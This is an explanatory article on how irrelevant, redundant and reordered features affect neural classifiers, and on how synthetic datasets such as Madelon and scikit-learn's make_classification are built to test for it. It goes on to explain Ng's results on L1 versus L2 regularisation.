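# How irrelevant, redundant and reordered input features affect neural classifiers, and how synthetic datasets test for it

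## What are irrelevant, redundant and correlated features?

A classifier is a rule that takes a list of measurements, called features, and returns a category, called the label. In a medical example from *Wrappers for feature subset selection* (Kohavi and John, 1997), the features are a patient's age, weight and blood pressure, and the label records whether a physician found heart disease. In a table of this data, each row is a patient and each feature is a column. In an image, every pixel is a feature.

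A learning algorithm builds the classifier from training data, which are labeled rows. The classifier's accuracy is the share of right answers on test data, which are rows not used in training. Real tables are rarely tidy. A hospital's table might list weight in both kilograms and pounds, next to a receipt number unrelated to the patient's heart, with the columns in whatever order the software exported them. A good classifier should cope with all of this, and researchers can test whether neural networks do.

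The simplest neural network for such data is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each unit in its first layer multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Later layers do the same with the outputs of the layer before, and the last one produces a score for each label. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that reduce the error on the training rows. An MLP distinguishes features only by their position in the list.

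### Relevance and redundancy

Suppose a table has three columns. The first, x1, holds random numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The label is 1 when x1 is positive and 0 otherwise. The second column, x2, is a noisy copy of x1, made by adding a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The third, x3, is random noise generated independently of everything else. This is a synthetic dataset, meaning that its data are generated by a specified procedure, which is useful because the role of every column is known for certain. The only informative feature, meaning one used to generate the label, is x1.

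The best rule that uses only x1 is always right. The best rule that uses only x2 is right about 85 percent of the time, because the error pushes some small values of x1 across zero. A rule that uses only x3 can do no better than random guessing.

Conditional independence turns these differences into definitions. Write S for some set of other features. A feature x adds nothing to S if the probability of each label y is the same with x as without it:

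P(y | x, S) = P(y | S)

A feature is irrelevant if this equation holds for every possible S, including the empty set. A feature is redundant if it helps predict the label for some choices of S, but the equation holds once S contains certain other features. In the example, x3 is irrelevant, and the noisy copy x2 is redundant because x1 alone determines the label. Redundancy isn't always mutual, since x1 still adds a good deal of information about the label when S = {x2}.

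The words "every possible S" matter because a feature that is useless alone can be useful alongside another. Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral (2021), in *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection*, describe an input corrupted by noise that is independent of both the input's true value and the label. The noise alone doesn't help predict the label, but a learner that also has the corrupted input can use the noise to undo the corruption. The same thing would happen in the three-column table if x3 were the error added to x1 to make x2. Then x3 alone would still predict nothing, but x2 minus x3 would equal x1 exactly. The recipe therefore has to draw x3 separately from that error.

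Wollstadt and colleagues use a framework that splits the information two features carry about a label into four parts: one unique to each feature, one that both share, and one available only from the two together (the synergistic part). In the example, the label carries one bit. The shared part works out to about 0.54 of that bit, the other 0.46 is unique to x1, and nothing is unique to x2 or synergistic. In the altered recipe, where x3 is the error in x2, x2 and x3 together give the whole bit, and 0.46 of it is synergistic.

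Kohavi and John arrived at a closely related distinction because the older definitions disagreed with each other. Their test case had five binary features. The label was the exclusive-or of X1 and X2 (it is 1 when exactly one of them is 1), X4 was the negation of X2, and X5 was the negation of X3. Of four definitions of relevance then in circulation, one made all five features relevant, another made none of them relevant, and two picked out X1 alone. Kohavi and John proposed two degrees instead:

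- A feature is strongly relevant if removing it, and only it, makes the best possible classifier worse.
- A feature is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant, but there is some subset of the other features to which adding it improves the best possible classifier.

All other features are irrelevant. In their test case, X1 is strongly relevant, X2 and X4 are weakly relevant because either can replace the other, and X3 and X5 are irrelevant. In the three-column table, x1 is strongly relevant and x2 is weakly relevant. The terms "redundant" and "weakly relevant" are equivalent whenever S can be all the other columns in the table, which is always true for a noisy copy in the same table as its original.

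If an exact copy of x1 is added to the table, x1 stops being strongly relevant, because removing it no longer loses any information. The label is still generated from x1, but no amount of data could show which of the two features was used. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) likewise notes that when features are identical, the smallest sufficient set may not be unique.

Some papers call irrelevant features "null", but work on knockoffs, a statistical method that adds fake features as a control, uses the word more broadly. *Derandomizing Knockoffs* (2020) defines a feature as null if it is independent of the label given all the other features. That definition includes both x2 and x3, so a method that discards every null feature in this sense discards redundant features as well as irrelevant ones.

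### What an ideal classifier does

The Bayes classifier uses the true probabilities and always chooses the most probable label. Kohavi and John note that extra features can never lower its accuracy. On the three-column table, it predicts the label from the sign of x1, so changing only x2 or x3 does not affect its prediction. Without the x1 column, it uses the sign of x2 instead, with 85 percent accuracy, and still does not use x3.

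A network learns from only a finite number of rows. In those rows, x2 agrees with the label most of the time, and x3 may agree slightly more than half the time by chance, so the network can easily put some weight on both.

Relevance is also a property of the data, so a particular learner may need a feature that is irrelevant. Kohavi and John give the example of a linear classifier whose threshold is fixed at zero. A feature that always equals 1 is irrelevant by any definition, but this classifier needs it because the feature's weight serves as the missing threshold. They think such cases are rare in practice and that irrelevant features should generally be removed.

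### Correlation is a different matter

Correlated features are features whose values vary together. They are not necessarily redundant, as Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) show with a set of small examples in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*. Some authors still treat the two terms as synonyms. *Variable Selection in Data Analysis* (2024), for example, defines a redundant feature as one "correlated with another relevant feature", which is too loose.

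Two features can be correlated without either being redundant. In one example, both features average −1 in one class and +1 in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Their correlation across the whole dataset is 0.5 because both depend on the class. Either feature alone gives about 84 percent accuracy, but averaging the two cancels some of the noise and raises accuracy to about 92 percent.

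Guyon and Elisseeff then vary how the noise in the two features is correlated within each class, without changing either feature's own distribution. If the noise is identical in both features, they are perfectly correlated within each class and the second is redundant. If one feature is too high by almost exactly as much as the other is too low, adding them cancels nearly all the noise and separates the classes cleanly. The two features are then almost perfectly anti-correlated within each class, but a learner that dropped one as a duplicate would fall back to 84 percent accuracy.

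Features can also be redundant when they are only weakly correlated. Kohavi and John note that a category such as a car's colour is usually fed to a neural network as one column per colour, set to 1 for that colour and 0 otherwise. With four equally common colours, any two columns have a correlation of only −1/3. Yet each column is completely redundant given the other three, because it must be 1 if they are all 0, and 0 if any of them is 1.

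*Synthetic Data for Feature Selection* (Kamalov, Sulieman and Cherukuri, 2022) uses "correlated" in another sense, only for columns that match the label in about 70 percent of rows. The relevant features in its datasets fully determine the label, so such a column adds no information beyond theirs and is redundant in the terms used above.

### Three effects that are easy to confuse

A complaint that a network "can't handle" useless features may refer to any of three things, and they call for different measurements.

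Extra features can lower a model's accuracy. To measure this effect, researchers train the model with and without them and compare the results. Kohavi and John tested C4.5, an algorithm that learns decision trees, on a standard artificial problem with three relevant and three irrelevant features. It built a tree with 15 decision points, five of which tested irrelevant features. Its error rate was 24.3 percent, compared with 11.1 percent when it was given only the relevant features.

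Another fault is dependence on an irrelevant value. To test for it, the tester changes x3 in a test row, without retraining the classifier, and checks whether the output changes. Even a classifier with high accuracy can have this fault. For example, a classifier for the three-column table that answers 1 whenever x1 + 0.1·x3 is positive would have an accuracy of about 97 percent. But its score changes on every row when x3 changes, and its answer can flip when x1 is close to zero.

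The last is order sensitivity, which is how much predictions change when the columns are reordered. It can occur even when no features are irrelevant or redundant. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, tested it on synthetic regression data, where the target is a number rather than a class. Their tables had ten independent features, all of which contributed to the target. They ran TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, which is a network pretrained on many tables. It predicts on a new table by in-context learning, taking the labelled rows as input without updating its weights. Shuffling the columns changed its average error by between 0.75 and 3.04 percent, depending on the number of labelled rows. The effect can be larger on classification tasks. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, found that column order alone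 could shift accuracy by up to 8 percentage points.

### Three meanings of order

Those experiments reordered the columns consistently, using the same new order for the training and test data. This leaves the task unchanged, so a model's predictions should not change either. A model is permutation invariant if its predictions stay exactly the same under such reordering. From here on, "order sensitivity" refers only to sensitivity to consistent reordering.

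If an MLP is retrained from the same random seed after its input columns are reordered, the new network will differ slightly from the old one because each feature is paired with different starting weights. Changing the seed also changes these pairings, so it is a fair baseline for measuring the effect of reordering. Liu and colleagues compared the two and found that each changed the MLP's average error by about 0.01 percent, with no significant difference between them.

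Reordering the columns only at test time breaks any model that relies on position. Suppose an MLP has learned the right rule for the three-column table, which is to answer 1 if the first number is positive. Swapping x1 and x3 in the test rows makes it use the sign of pure noise, which gives 50 percent accuracy. Swapping x1 and x2 gives 85 percent. Permutation invariance does not prevent this, because it covers only the case where both parts of the data are reordered in the same way. A tabular foundation model would also go wrong if its labelled rows came in one column order and its test rows in another. A classifier that ignored column order would have a different problem. The rows (1.2, 0.9, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.9, 1.2) contain the same three numbers, but the first has label 1 and the second has label 0, so it could not get both right. A failure under this kind of shuffling points to a mistake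 in preparing the data and is little evidence about the model.

The order of the training examples (the rows) can also affect what a network learns. An MLP updates its weights after each small batch of rows, and *The Order Is The Message* (2026) explains that these updates do not commute, so the same batches in a different order can lead to a different solution. According to *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022), practitioners usually reshuffle the rows before each pass through the data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) identifies three sources of randomness in training: row order, the starting weights and random alterations of the training data. It varies one while holding the other two fixed.

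A model can be far less sensitive to row order than to column order. *TabK* (2026) says that TabPFN processes rows as an unordered set but is only approximately invariant to column order in practice, without a guarantee of exact invariance. Liu and colleagues' regression results fit that description fairly well. Reversing the rows still changed TabPFN's average error by 0.20 to 1.36 percent, but shuffling the columns changed it more at every number of labelled rows they tried.

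## How are test datasets with known irrelevant and redundant features built?

In a real table, nobody knows for certain which features are irrelevant. Researchers who want to measure the effects described above therefore make their own tables, or add columns of their own to real ones. Most recipes follow roughly the same steps:

A dataset generator first creates n rows of k informative features and computes the label from those features alone. It then adds m redundant features, which are functions of the informative ones, with fresh noise if wanted, and q irrelevant features, which it draws without using the informative features or the label. Finally, it joins all the columns into one dataset and records whether each is informative, redundant or irrelevant.

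order = random permutation of the k+m+q columns
X, role = X[:, order], role[order]      # save order too
train, test = random split of the rows
```

The label depends only on the informative features. Each redundant feature is a function of those features, perhaps with independent noise, so it adds no information about the label once they are known. The program has to generate new noise for each column and should then discard it, so that the noise doesn't become a column itself, as it did in the altered recipe for x3.

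Some programs swap the first two steps, picking a label for each row and then drawing the informative features from a distribution that depends on it. The distributions for the two labels usually overlap, so even the Bayes classifier makes some errors, whereas a label computed by a fixed rule allows perfect accuracy.

In *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?*, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023) reshuffled the columns for every round of testing so that a method would gain nothing if its importance scores depended on column position. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) always kept the informative features in the first columns, and also switched off TabPFN's own feature shuffling to remove randomness. In that set-up, a preference for early columns would look the same as a preference for informative ones.

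### Madelon

The best-known dataset of this kind is Madelon, whose construction Guyon (2003), in *Design of experiments for the NIPS 2003 variable selection benchmark*, describes in full. It was the only artificial dataset of the five in a feature selection contest that drew 78 research groups. According to Guyon, Gunn and colleagues, in *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*, the organisers wanted a problem in which no feature is informative by itself. The program works like this:

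1. A cube in five dimensions has 2⁵ = 32 corners, and here every coordinate of a corner is either 2 or −2. The program gives 16 corners, picked at random, to each class.
2. Around each corner it draws a cluster of 250 points. Each point starts as five independent standard normal values. The program multiplies them by a random 5 × 5 matrix, which stretches and tilts the cluster, and moves the result to the corner. These are the five informative features.
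3. It makes five redundant features, each a random weighted sum of the informative five.
4. It repeats ten features, picked at random from the ten it has so far.
5. It adds 480 irrelevant features of standard normal noise.
6. It reassigns 1 percent of the labels at random, shifts and rescales each column, and shuffles the rows and columns. Finally it multiplies every value by its own random factor, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

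The full MADELON dataset has 8,000 points in 500 columns. The published part has 4,400 points, which the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *MADELON* (2008) lists as 2,000 for training, 600 for validation and 1,800 for testing. Guyon held back two more test sets of 1,800 in case the organisers needed to check that contestants had used only the features they declared. The repository describes the five weighted sums and ten repeats together as 15 redundant columns that are linear combinations of the informative ones.

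Guyon sized the test set by a rule of thumb, dividing 100 by the expected error rate so that there would be about 100 errors to count. The expected error rate was about 10 percent, which gave 1,000 rows, and Guyon kept 1,800 to be safe.

A single feature is of little use here. If the first coordinate is positive, 16 corners remain possible, and about eight of them belong to each class. The corners are assigned to classes at random, so the split is often slightly uneven, such as nine to seven, and a single feature can carry a faint signal. Guyon's scatter plots also show the two classes overlapping completely for every pair of features. A learner has to combine all five dimensions to tell the classes apart.

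The random noise in the last step gives two copies of the same feature different errors, so averaging them cancels some of the noise, as in Guyon and Elisseeff's example. Madelon's "redundant" features therefore still add a little information. Without that noise, they would be fully redundant. A learner could also lose all five informative columns without losing information, because five different weighted sums of five numbers are normally enough to solve for the numbers.

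### The same controls in scikit-learn

scikit-learn's *sklearn.datasets.make_classification* documents a version of Guyon's program that anyone can run in Python, as part of a free library of machine learning tools. Its parameters correspond closely to the steps above.

| Parameter | What it sets | Default | Madelon's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| `n_samples` | rows | 100 | 4,400 |
| `n_features` | columns in total | 20 | 500 |
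| `n_informative` | informative features | 2 | 5 |
| `n_redundant` | weighted sums of the informative features | 2 | 5 |
| `n_repeated` | copies of informative or redundant features | 0 | 10 |
| `n_clusters_per_class` | clusters for each label | 2 | 16 |
| `class_sep` | distance of each corner from zero, per coordinate | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| `flip_y` | share of labels reassigned at random | 0.01 | 0.01 |

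No parameter sets the number of irrelevant features. They fill the remaining columns, so the default settings produce 16 of them. With two classes, about half of the reassigned labels keep their original class, so a `flip_y` of 0.01 makes only about 0.5 percent of labels wrong.

There can't be more clusters than corners, and Madelon has a cluster at every corner. With fewer clusters, some corners stay empty, and if the two classes share a coordinate, the corresponding "informative" feature separates them only weakly.

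By default the function shuffles both rows and columns and returns only the data and the labels, so the tester doesn't know which features are irrelevant or redundant. Since version 1.7, setting `return_X_y=False` also returns a list of each column's role. In older versions the tester can turn shuffling off, which puts the informative features first, then the redundant ones, the repeats and the noise. This also leaves the rows sorted by cluster, so the tester has to shuffle them before splitting the data.

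scikit-learn's *_samples_generator.py*, the source code of the function, differs from Guyon's program in two ways that matter for testing. It leaves out the final noise, so with default settings the repeats are exact copies. It also has no way to reuse the random matrices from an earlier run, which Guyon's program accepts as inputs. A second call with a new seed therefore produces a new problem, with different clusters and different weighted sums, and a model trained on the first table would be useless on the second. To get matching training and test data, the tester should draw one large table and split it.

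### Redundant features with a chosen correlation

Testers often want a copy that resembles its original to a known degree. Let x be a feature with mean 0 and variance 1, let e be fresh noise with the same mean and variance, and let r be the desired correlation, between −1 and 1. The new feature is

x′ = r·x + √(1 − r²)·e

The new feature x′ has variance r² + (1 − r²) = 1, the same as the original's, and its correlation with x is r. For r = 0.95, the formula becomes x′ = 0.95x + 0.312e, so a row with x = 1.2 and e = −0.5 gets x′ = 0.98. The noise accounts for 9.75 percent of the new feature's variance.

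A copy that has a correlation of 0.95 with the original feature can still predict the label less accurately. If x and e are normal and the label is the sign of x, the sign of x′ matches the label with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is 90 percent for r = 0.95 and 95.5 percent for r = 0.99. The noisy copy x2 in the three-column table has a correlation of 0.894 with x1, which gives the 85 percent accuracy quoted earlier. Its variance is 1.25 because its construction adds noise to x1 without first scaling x1 down. The formula above does scale the original down, so the copy has the same variance and a model can't tell the two apart by their spread.

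For a whole group of features, the tester writes down a matrix R with ones on the diagonal and the desired correlations elsewhere. The next step is to find a lower triangular matrix L, meaning one with zeros above the diagonal, such that

R = L·Lᵀ

This is the Cholesky factorisation, which any numerical library can compute. Multiplying L by a column of independent standard normal values e gives a row of features, x = L·e, whose correlations are those in R. With two features, the second row of L is (r, √(1 − r²)), which matches the single-copy formula. With three features that all correlate at 0.95, the third row is (0.95, 0.152, 0.273), so each further copy combines the earlier noise values with a new one.

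Some choices of R are impossible. If x1 and x3 each have a correlation of 0.95 with x2, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.805, and the factorisation fails if that entry of R is lower.

Whether a group of features is redundant depends on which of them the label rule uses. *How important is data quality?* (Morán-Fernández, Bólon-Canedo and Alonso-Betanzos, 2021) uses three datasets whose relevant features come from a multivariate normal distribution with a chosen covariance matrix. The smallest has 75 rows, 20 relevant features in two groups, and 4,000 irrelevant features. A feature selection method has to pick one feature from each group, which is a sensible way to score it when several features are interchangeable.

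### Copies, mixtures and curves

An exact copy of a feature adds no information, so it tests only how a learner handles duplication. A negated copy of a yes-or-no feature is just as redundant, but the duplication is less obvious. Kamalov and colleagues use negation to make the redundant features in their binary datasets.

A redundant feature that is a linear mixture of informative features can be more useful alone than any of them. Guyon demonstrates the Madelon program on a small exclusive-or problem with two informative features, where one class has clusters at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Neither feature is useful alone, but one of the redundant mixtures separates the classes fairly well by itself. The sum x1 + x2, for example, is close to 2 or −2 for the first class and close to 0 for the second, so a learner could classify most rows correctly from that column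 alone. It is therefore reasonable for a network to rely on such a feature.

Hu and Ghelichi wanted redundant features that were harder to recognise, so they wrote a generator on top of `make_classification`. It randomly picks one of four transformations: the square of an informative feature, the product of the two informative features, the sine, or the exponential after limiting the value to between −3 and 3. It then multiplies the result by a factor between 0.5 and 2 and shifts it.

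Hu and Ghelichi call these features "nonlinearly correlated", but their linear correlations vary a lot. For a standard normal x, the correlation is about 0.92 with its sine, 0.80 with the limited exponential, and zero with its square. The transformations also preserve different amounts of information. The exponential can be undone for nearly every row, so it works almost like an exact copy. The square loses the sign, so if the label is the sign of x and x is symmetric around zero, the square is irrelevant. A table with "128 correlated features" made this way contains some columns that could replace an informative feature and some that couldn't, so it would help to record which transformation produced each one.

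### Label rules that isolate one difficulty

Madelon combines many difficulties at once. Other recipes use a simple formula for the label, so that a failure is easier to trace.

The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced a much-used function in 1991 for testing regression methods:

y = 10·sin(π·x1·x2) + 20·(x3 − 0.5)² + 10·x4 + 5·x5 + noise

The function has an interaction between x1 and x2, a U-shaped effect of x3, a strong linear effect of x4 and a weak linear effect of x5. All features are uniform between 0 and 1, and the tester adds as many irrelevant ones as needed, usually starting with five. The tester can turn the task into a classification problem by labeling each row by whether y is above its median. Without the noise term, x3 and x5 each account for about 9 percent of the variance of y, but x3 has zero correlation with y because the curve falls as much as it rises. A learner that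 finds x5 and misses x3 is therefore probably having trouble with the curve rather than with a weak signal.

Passemiers and colleagues built classification datasets with 1,000 rows, again with features uniform between 0 and 1. In the ring dataset, a row is positive if the point (x0, x1) lies close to a circle of radius 0.35 around the centre of the square:

|√((x0 − 0.5)² + (x1 − 0.5)²) − 0.35| ≤ 0.1151

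The band is wide enough to make about half of the rows positive. No straight line separates the classes, and neither feature has a linear relationship with the class, though each carries some information on its own. The share of positive rows is zero when x0 is very near 0 or 1, rises to about 80 percent as x0 moves inward, and falls to 46 percent in the middle. The ring therefore tests whether a learner can find a curved pattern. A method that looks at one feature at a time might detect part of this pattern if it looks for more than a linear trend.

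In the XOR dataset, a row is positive if (x0 − 0.5)(0.5 − x1) ≥ 0, which marks two opposite quarters of the square. For any x0, exactly half of the possible x1 values make the row positive, so neither feature carries any information about the label without the other. The label depends only on their interaction, so a method that screens features one by one can find the pair only by luck. Parity extends this to more features by setting the label to 1 if an odd number of bits are 1. With three bits, even two of them together carry no information about the label without the third. Morán-Fernández and colleagues use a version with 64 rows, three bits that determine the label, a copy of each and six random bits.

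Passemiers and colleagues then combined the patterns to make the task even harder. In one dataset, a row is positive if it meets either the ring rule on two features or the XOR rule on two others, with stricter thresholds to keep the classes balanced. In another, a row can also be positive based on a noisy sum of two more features. They then repeatedly doubled the total number of features, from 8 to 2,048, while keeping 1,000 rows. The irrelevant features had the same uniform distribution as the informative ones, so a method could not identify the informative features by their variance.

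Having few rows also makes the task harder, because random features can match the label by chance. The XOR-100 dataset used by Morán-Fernández and colleagues has 50 rows, two informative binary features and 97 random ones. The random feature that best matches the label or its opposite will typically do so in about 34 of the 50 rows, while each informative feature alone matches the label in about 25.

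### Shuffled copies of real columns

Generated noise usually follows a normal or uniform distribution, but real columns often don't. A hospital's billing column, for example, may be mostly zeros with a few huge values. The half-synthetic method copies some columns from a real table and randomly shuffles the values within each copy. Shuffling a copy of the weight column reassigns the weights to patients at random, which keeps the column's distribution, including any odd spikes, but breaks its link to the label.

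Guyon used this method for two of the real datasets in the contest. The task in ARCENE is to distinguish cancer patients from healthy people using mass spectra, which record the masses of molecules in a sample. It has 7,000 real features and 3,000 shuffled ones. Guyon took the shuffled ones from the least informative stretches of the spectrum. The task in GISETTE is to tell whether a handwritten digit is a 4 or a 9. Its 5,000 features are pixels and products of pairs of pixels, and half of them are shuffled products. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues also added shuffled columns to real tables to test TabPFN in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025).

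Shuffling each copied column separately also breaks its relationships with the other columns. The tester can preserve the relationships among the copies by applying the same permutation to a whole block of them. Weight in kilograms and weight in pounds would then still match, though both would belong to the wrong patient. The resulting features are irrelevant but correlated with each other, as groups of real measurements often are.

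The shuffled columns are known to be irrelevant, but the roles of the original columns remain unknown. A tester can therefore count how many shuffled columns a feature-selection method selects, as the contest did, but cannot tell whether leaving out an original column was a mistake.

Random columns may also be too easy a test. *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* (2023) argues that real tables seldom contain pure noise and that feature selection methods remove it easily. It instead adds corrupted features, or second-order features computed from the existing ones, to real datasets. Every method it tested selected more of these than of the random features. The correct selection is less certain in these datasets, because a product of two real columns may make a pattern easier to learn and so be worth selecting.

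### Comparing two versions of one dataset

Once the tester knows every column's role, the natural experiment is a paired design, which means testing a model on two versions of a dataset that differ in one controlled change. The rows, labels and split stay the same. Useful pairs include:

- the informative features alone, and the same table with irrelevant features added;
- a table with 20 irrelevant features, and one where copies of informative features replace some of them;
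- a table, and the same table with its columns consistently reordered;
- a test set, and the same test set with new values in one irrelevant column, both given to the same trained model.

The second pair keeps the total number of features constant. Adding copies would also add features, so any change in the results could come from the redundancy or from the larger number of features. Hu and Ghelichi fixed the total at 512 features and raised the number of correlated ones from 1 to 128.

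Using the same test rows in both versions of a dataset makes small effects easier to detect. If a classifier got 90 percent of 1,000 rows right on one version and 89 percent on the other, and the two versions had separate test rows, the one-point drop would mean little, because chance would produce differences with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. With the same rows, the tester can compare the results row by row. If 12 rows went from right to wrong and 2 went from wrong to right, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1.3 percent of the time. This is the McNemar test, which the contest organisers used to compare entries. It covers only one trained model on each version, so the tester still has to repeat the comparison with other seeds and other generated tables.

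The pairing is easy to break by accident. scikit-learn's generator takes all its random draws from a single stream, so raising `n_features` with the same seed leaves the informative values unchanged but changes which labels are reassigned and how the rows are shuffled. Raising `n_samples` is worse because it also changes the matrices that shape the clusters, and so the problem itself. This probably explains why ROC-AUC jumped between 0.873 and 0.995, with no trend, as Hu and Ghelichi added training rows in one series. ROC-AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random positive row a higher score than a random negative one. The safest approach is to generate the largest table once and make the smaller versions by deleting rows or columns.

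### Positive controls

A classifier that always outputs 1 would pass many of these tests, because its predictions don't change when irrelevant features change, copies are added or columns are reordered. A tester therefore needs a positive control, a change that should affect the result, to check that the model responds to informative features. A negative control is a case where a method should find nothing. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) uses a freshly generated `make_classification` dataset as a negative control. No language model could have been trained on it, so a method for detecting memorised data should find none.

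The simplest positive control is to shuffle the informative columns across the test rows, which should lower accuracy on a balanced two-class problem to about 50 percent. The redundant columns need the same row permutation. Otherwise, a model that relies on a redundant copy with a correlation of 0.95 could still be right 90 percent of the time, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the model does not respond to the signal.

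Another option is to weaken the signal and check that the score falls. Hu and Ghelichi halved the class separation (`class_sep`) from 1 to 0.5 in one set of runs. With up to 512 features, TabPFN's ROC-AUC was then about 0.88, compared with 0.99 or more in runs with the normal separation and a different seed. A ceiling effect alone therefore does not explain why the score stayed steady as irrelevant features were added.

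Dataset builders also need to check that the task can be solved. Guyon did this for Madelon by giving only the five informative features to a 3-nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each point by a vote of the three closest training points. Its error rate was 10 percent, compared with 41 percent for a simple linear method. A classifier that fails on Madelon has therefore failed to find or use information that the features contain.

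The tester should also confirm that the added features can do harm, by running a learner known to be sensitive to such features. Nearest-neighbour methods are a good choice, since irrelevant features distort the distances they depend on. If even they lose no accuracy, the test is too mild to show that another model is robust. Hollmann and colleagues included an MLP in their comparison, and the shuffled columns did hurt its performance. Hu and Ghelichi tested only TabPFN, so their results alone can't show how much of its stability came from the model and how much from an easy problem with two informative features and 1,500 rows.

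## Why do irrelevant features cost a neural network accuracy?

When training rows are limited, some irrelevant features correlate with the label by chance, and training gives them some weight. The correlation disappears on new rows, but the weight remains and adds noise to the network's score. The loss in accuracy depends on the number of features, the number of rows and the kind of learner.

### Chance correlations

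Suppose a table has 100 training rows, half labelled +1 and half −1, and one column of random numbers. The true correlation between the column and the label is zero, but in the sample it will typically be off by about 1/√100, or 0.1. With d such columns and n rows, the strongest correlation is around

√(2 ln d / n)

For 1,000 columns and 100 rows, this gives 0.37. The formula slightly overestimates for tables of this size, and a typical value is closer to 0.33. An informative feature with a correlation of 0.3 would be hard to spot in such a table, because two or three of the random columns would usually have a stronger correlation.

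Adding columns raises the strongest chance correlation slowly. A million columns would bring it to only 0.53. Adding rows lowers it faster, to 0.037 for 1,000 columns and 10,000 rows. A learner that only has to find one strong feature can therefore still work on a very wide table. A network combines all its inputs, so it also fits the many weak chance correlations, and their total effect grows much faster than the strongest one as columns are added.

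### How small weights add up

A linear classifier is enough to show this. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the informative feature be x1 = a·y + e, where a is the signal strength and e is standard normal noise. All the other features are standard normal noise. With a = 2, the sign of x1 alone gives the right label with probability Φ(2), or 97.7 percent, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below z.

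The classifier gives each feature a weight equal to the average of y times that feature over the n training rows. It then answers with the sign of the weighted sum. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, takes its first step in this same direction if gradient descent starts from zero weights and the classes are balanced. For n = 100, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The weight of x1 comes out close to a, which is 2.
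2. The weight of each irrelevant feature is pure chance, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n, or 0.1.
3. On a new row, x1 pushes the score towards the right label by a² = 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.
4. Each irrelevant feature adds its small weight times a fresh random value. These contributions are independent, so their variances add up to about d/n.

The accuracy is therefore about

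Φ(a² / √(a² + d/n))

| Features (d) | 100 training rows | 1,000 rows | 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 96% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 65% | 86% | 96% |

With 10,000 features and 100 rows, the irrelevant features together add noise with a standard deviation of 10 to a signal of 4. Each contributes little, because the largest of their weights is about 0.4. Deleting every weight below 0.5 would almost always leave only x1 and restore accuracy to 97.7 percent. The 100 rows therefore contained enough information, and the classifier lost accuracy because it used every feature.

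The two approaches also differ in how much data they need. Accuracy in the table depends only on d/n, so keeping the same accuracy with ten times as many features takes ten times as many rows. If the classifier deletes small weights, it only needs enough rows to keep the strongest chance correlation below the signal, and the number of rows needed grows with the logarithm of d.

### Ng's two theorems

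Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved that this contrast holds well beyond one example. The paper compares two forms of regularisation, which penalises large weights during training. An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, and an L2 penalty to the sum of their squares.

The difference matters most for small weights. The L2 penalty's pull towards zero weakens as a weight shrinks, so small weights remain nonzero. The L1 penalty's pull is the same for small and large weights, so a weight ends at exactly zero unless the data pull it away more strongly. In the linear example, L1 would act much like deleting the small weights. A strong L2 penalty would shrink all the weights by about the same factor, which leaves the sign of the score, and therefore the answers, unchanged.

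Ng's first theorem concerns logistic regression with an L1 penalty whose strength is chosen on held-out data. If some logistic model predicts well using only r of the d features, the trained classifier will, with high probability, perform nearly as well given enough training rows. A number of rows proportional to log d times a polynomial in r, the size of the weights and the required precision is enough. Going from 1,000 features to a million therefore only doubles this number if the other quantities stay fixed.

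The second theorem is about rotation-invariant learners. A rotation replaces the columns with mixtures of them while keeping all distances between rows the same. For example, rotating two columns by 45 degrees replaces x1 and x2 with u = (x1 + x2)/√2 and v = (x2 − x1)/√2. The rule "x1 is positive" then becomes "u is greater than v". A learner is rotation invariant if rotating the training and test rows together doesn't change its predictions, or their distribution if training is random. Both versions of the rule are equally hard for such a learner to learn, so it can't favour rules that use a single column.

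For any rotation-invariant learner, Ng proved that there is a classification problem in which the label depends only on whether x1 exceeds a threshold, and yet the learner needs at least on the order of d/ε rows to reach an error rate of ε reliably. The proof is short:

1. An older result states that for any learner, some linear rule in d dimensions takes on the order of d/ε rows to learn. That rule may use every feature.
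2. Rotate the data so that the rule's direction lines up with the first axis. The label now depends on x1 alone, and every other feature is unnecessary.
3. A rotation-invariant learner makes the same predictions on the rotated data, so it still needs just as many rows.

In the worst case, a rotation-invariant learner can therefore need as many training examples for a problem with one informative column as for the hardest linear problem with the same number of columns. The theorem doesn't imply that every such problem is hard. Ng discusses an apparent counterexample, the support vector machine, which is rotation invariant with most of its usual settings but has a good record in very high dimensions. It does well when the gap between the classes is large relative to the overall spread of the data. Irrelevant features increase the spread without widening the gap.

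Ng also ran an experiment with 100 examples, using 30 of them to choose the strength of the penalty. The features were normally distributed, and only one affected the label. As the total number of features rose to 1,000, logistic regression with an L1 penalty kept a very low error rate, while with an L2 penalty its error rate quickly climbed towards 50 percent. This agrees with the arithmetic above, which on this problem gives an error rate of about 43 percent for the averaging classifier with 1,000 features and 70 rows for fitting, and about 5.5 percent for the best possible classifier. The same pattern appeared with three informative features, and with 200 examples.

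### When does the theorem apply to a network?

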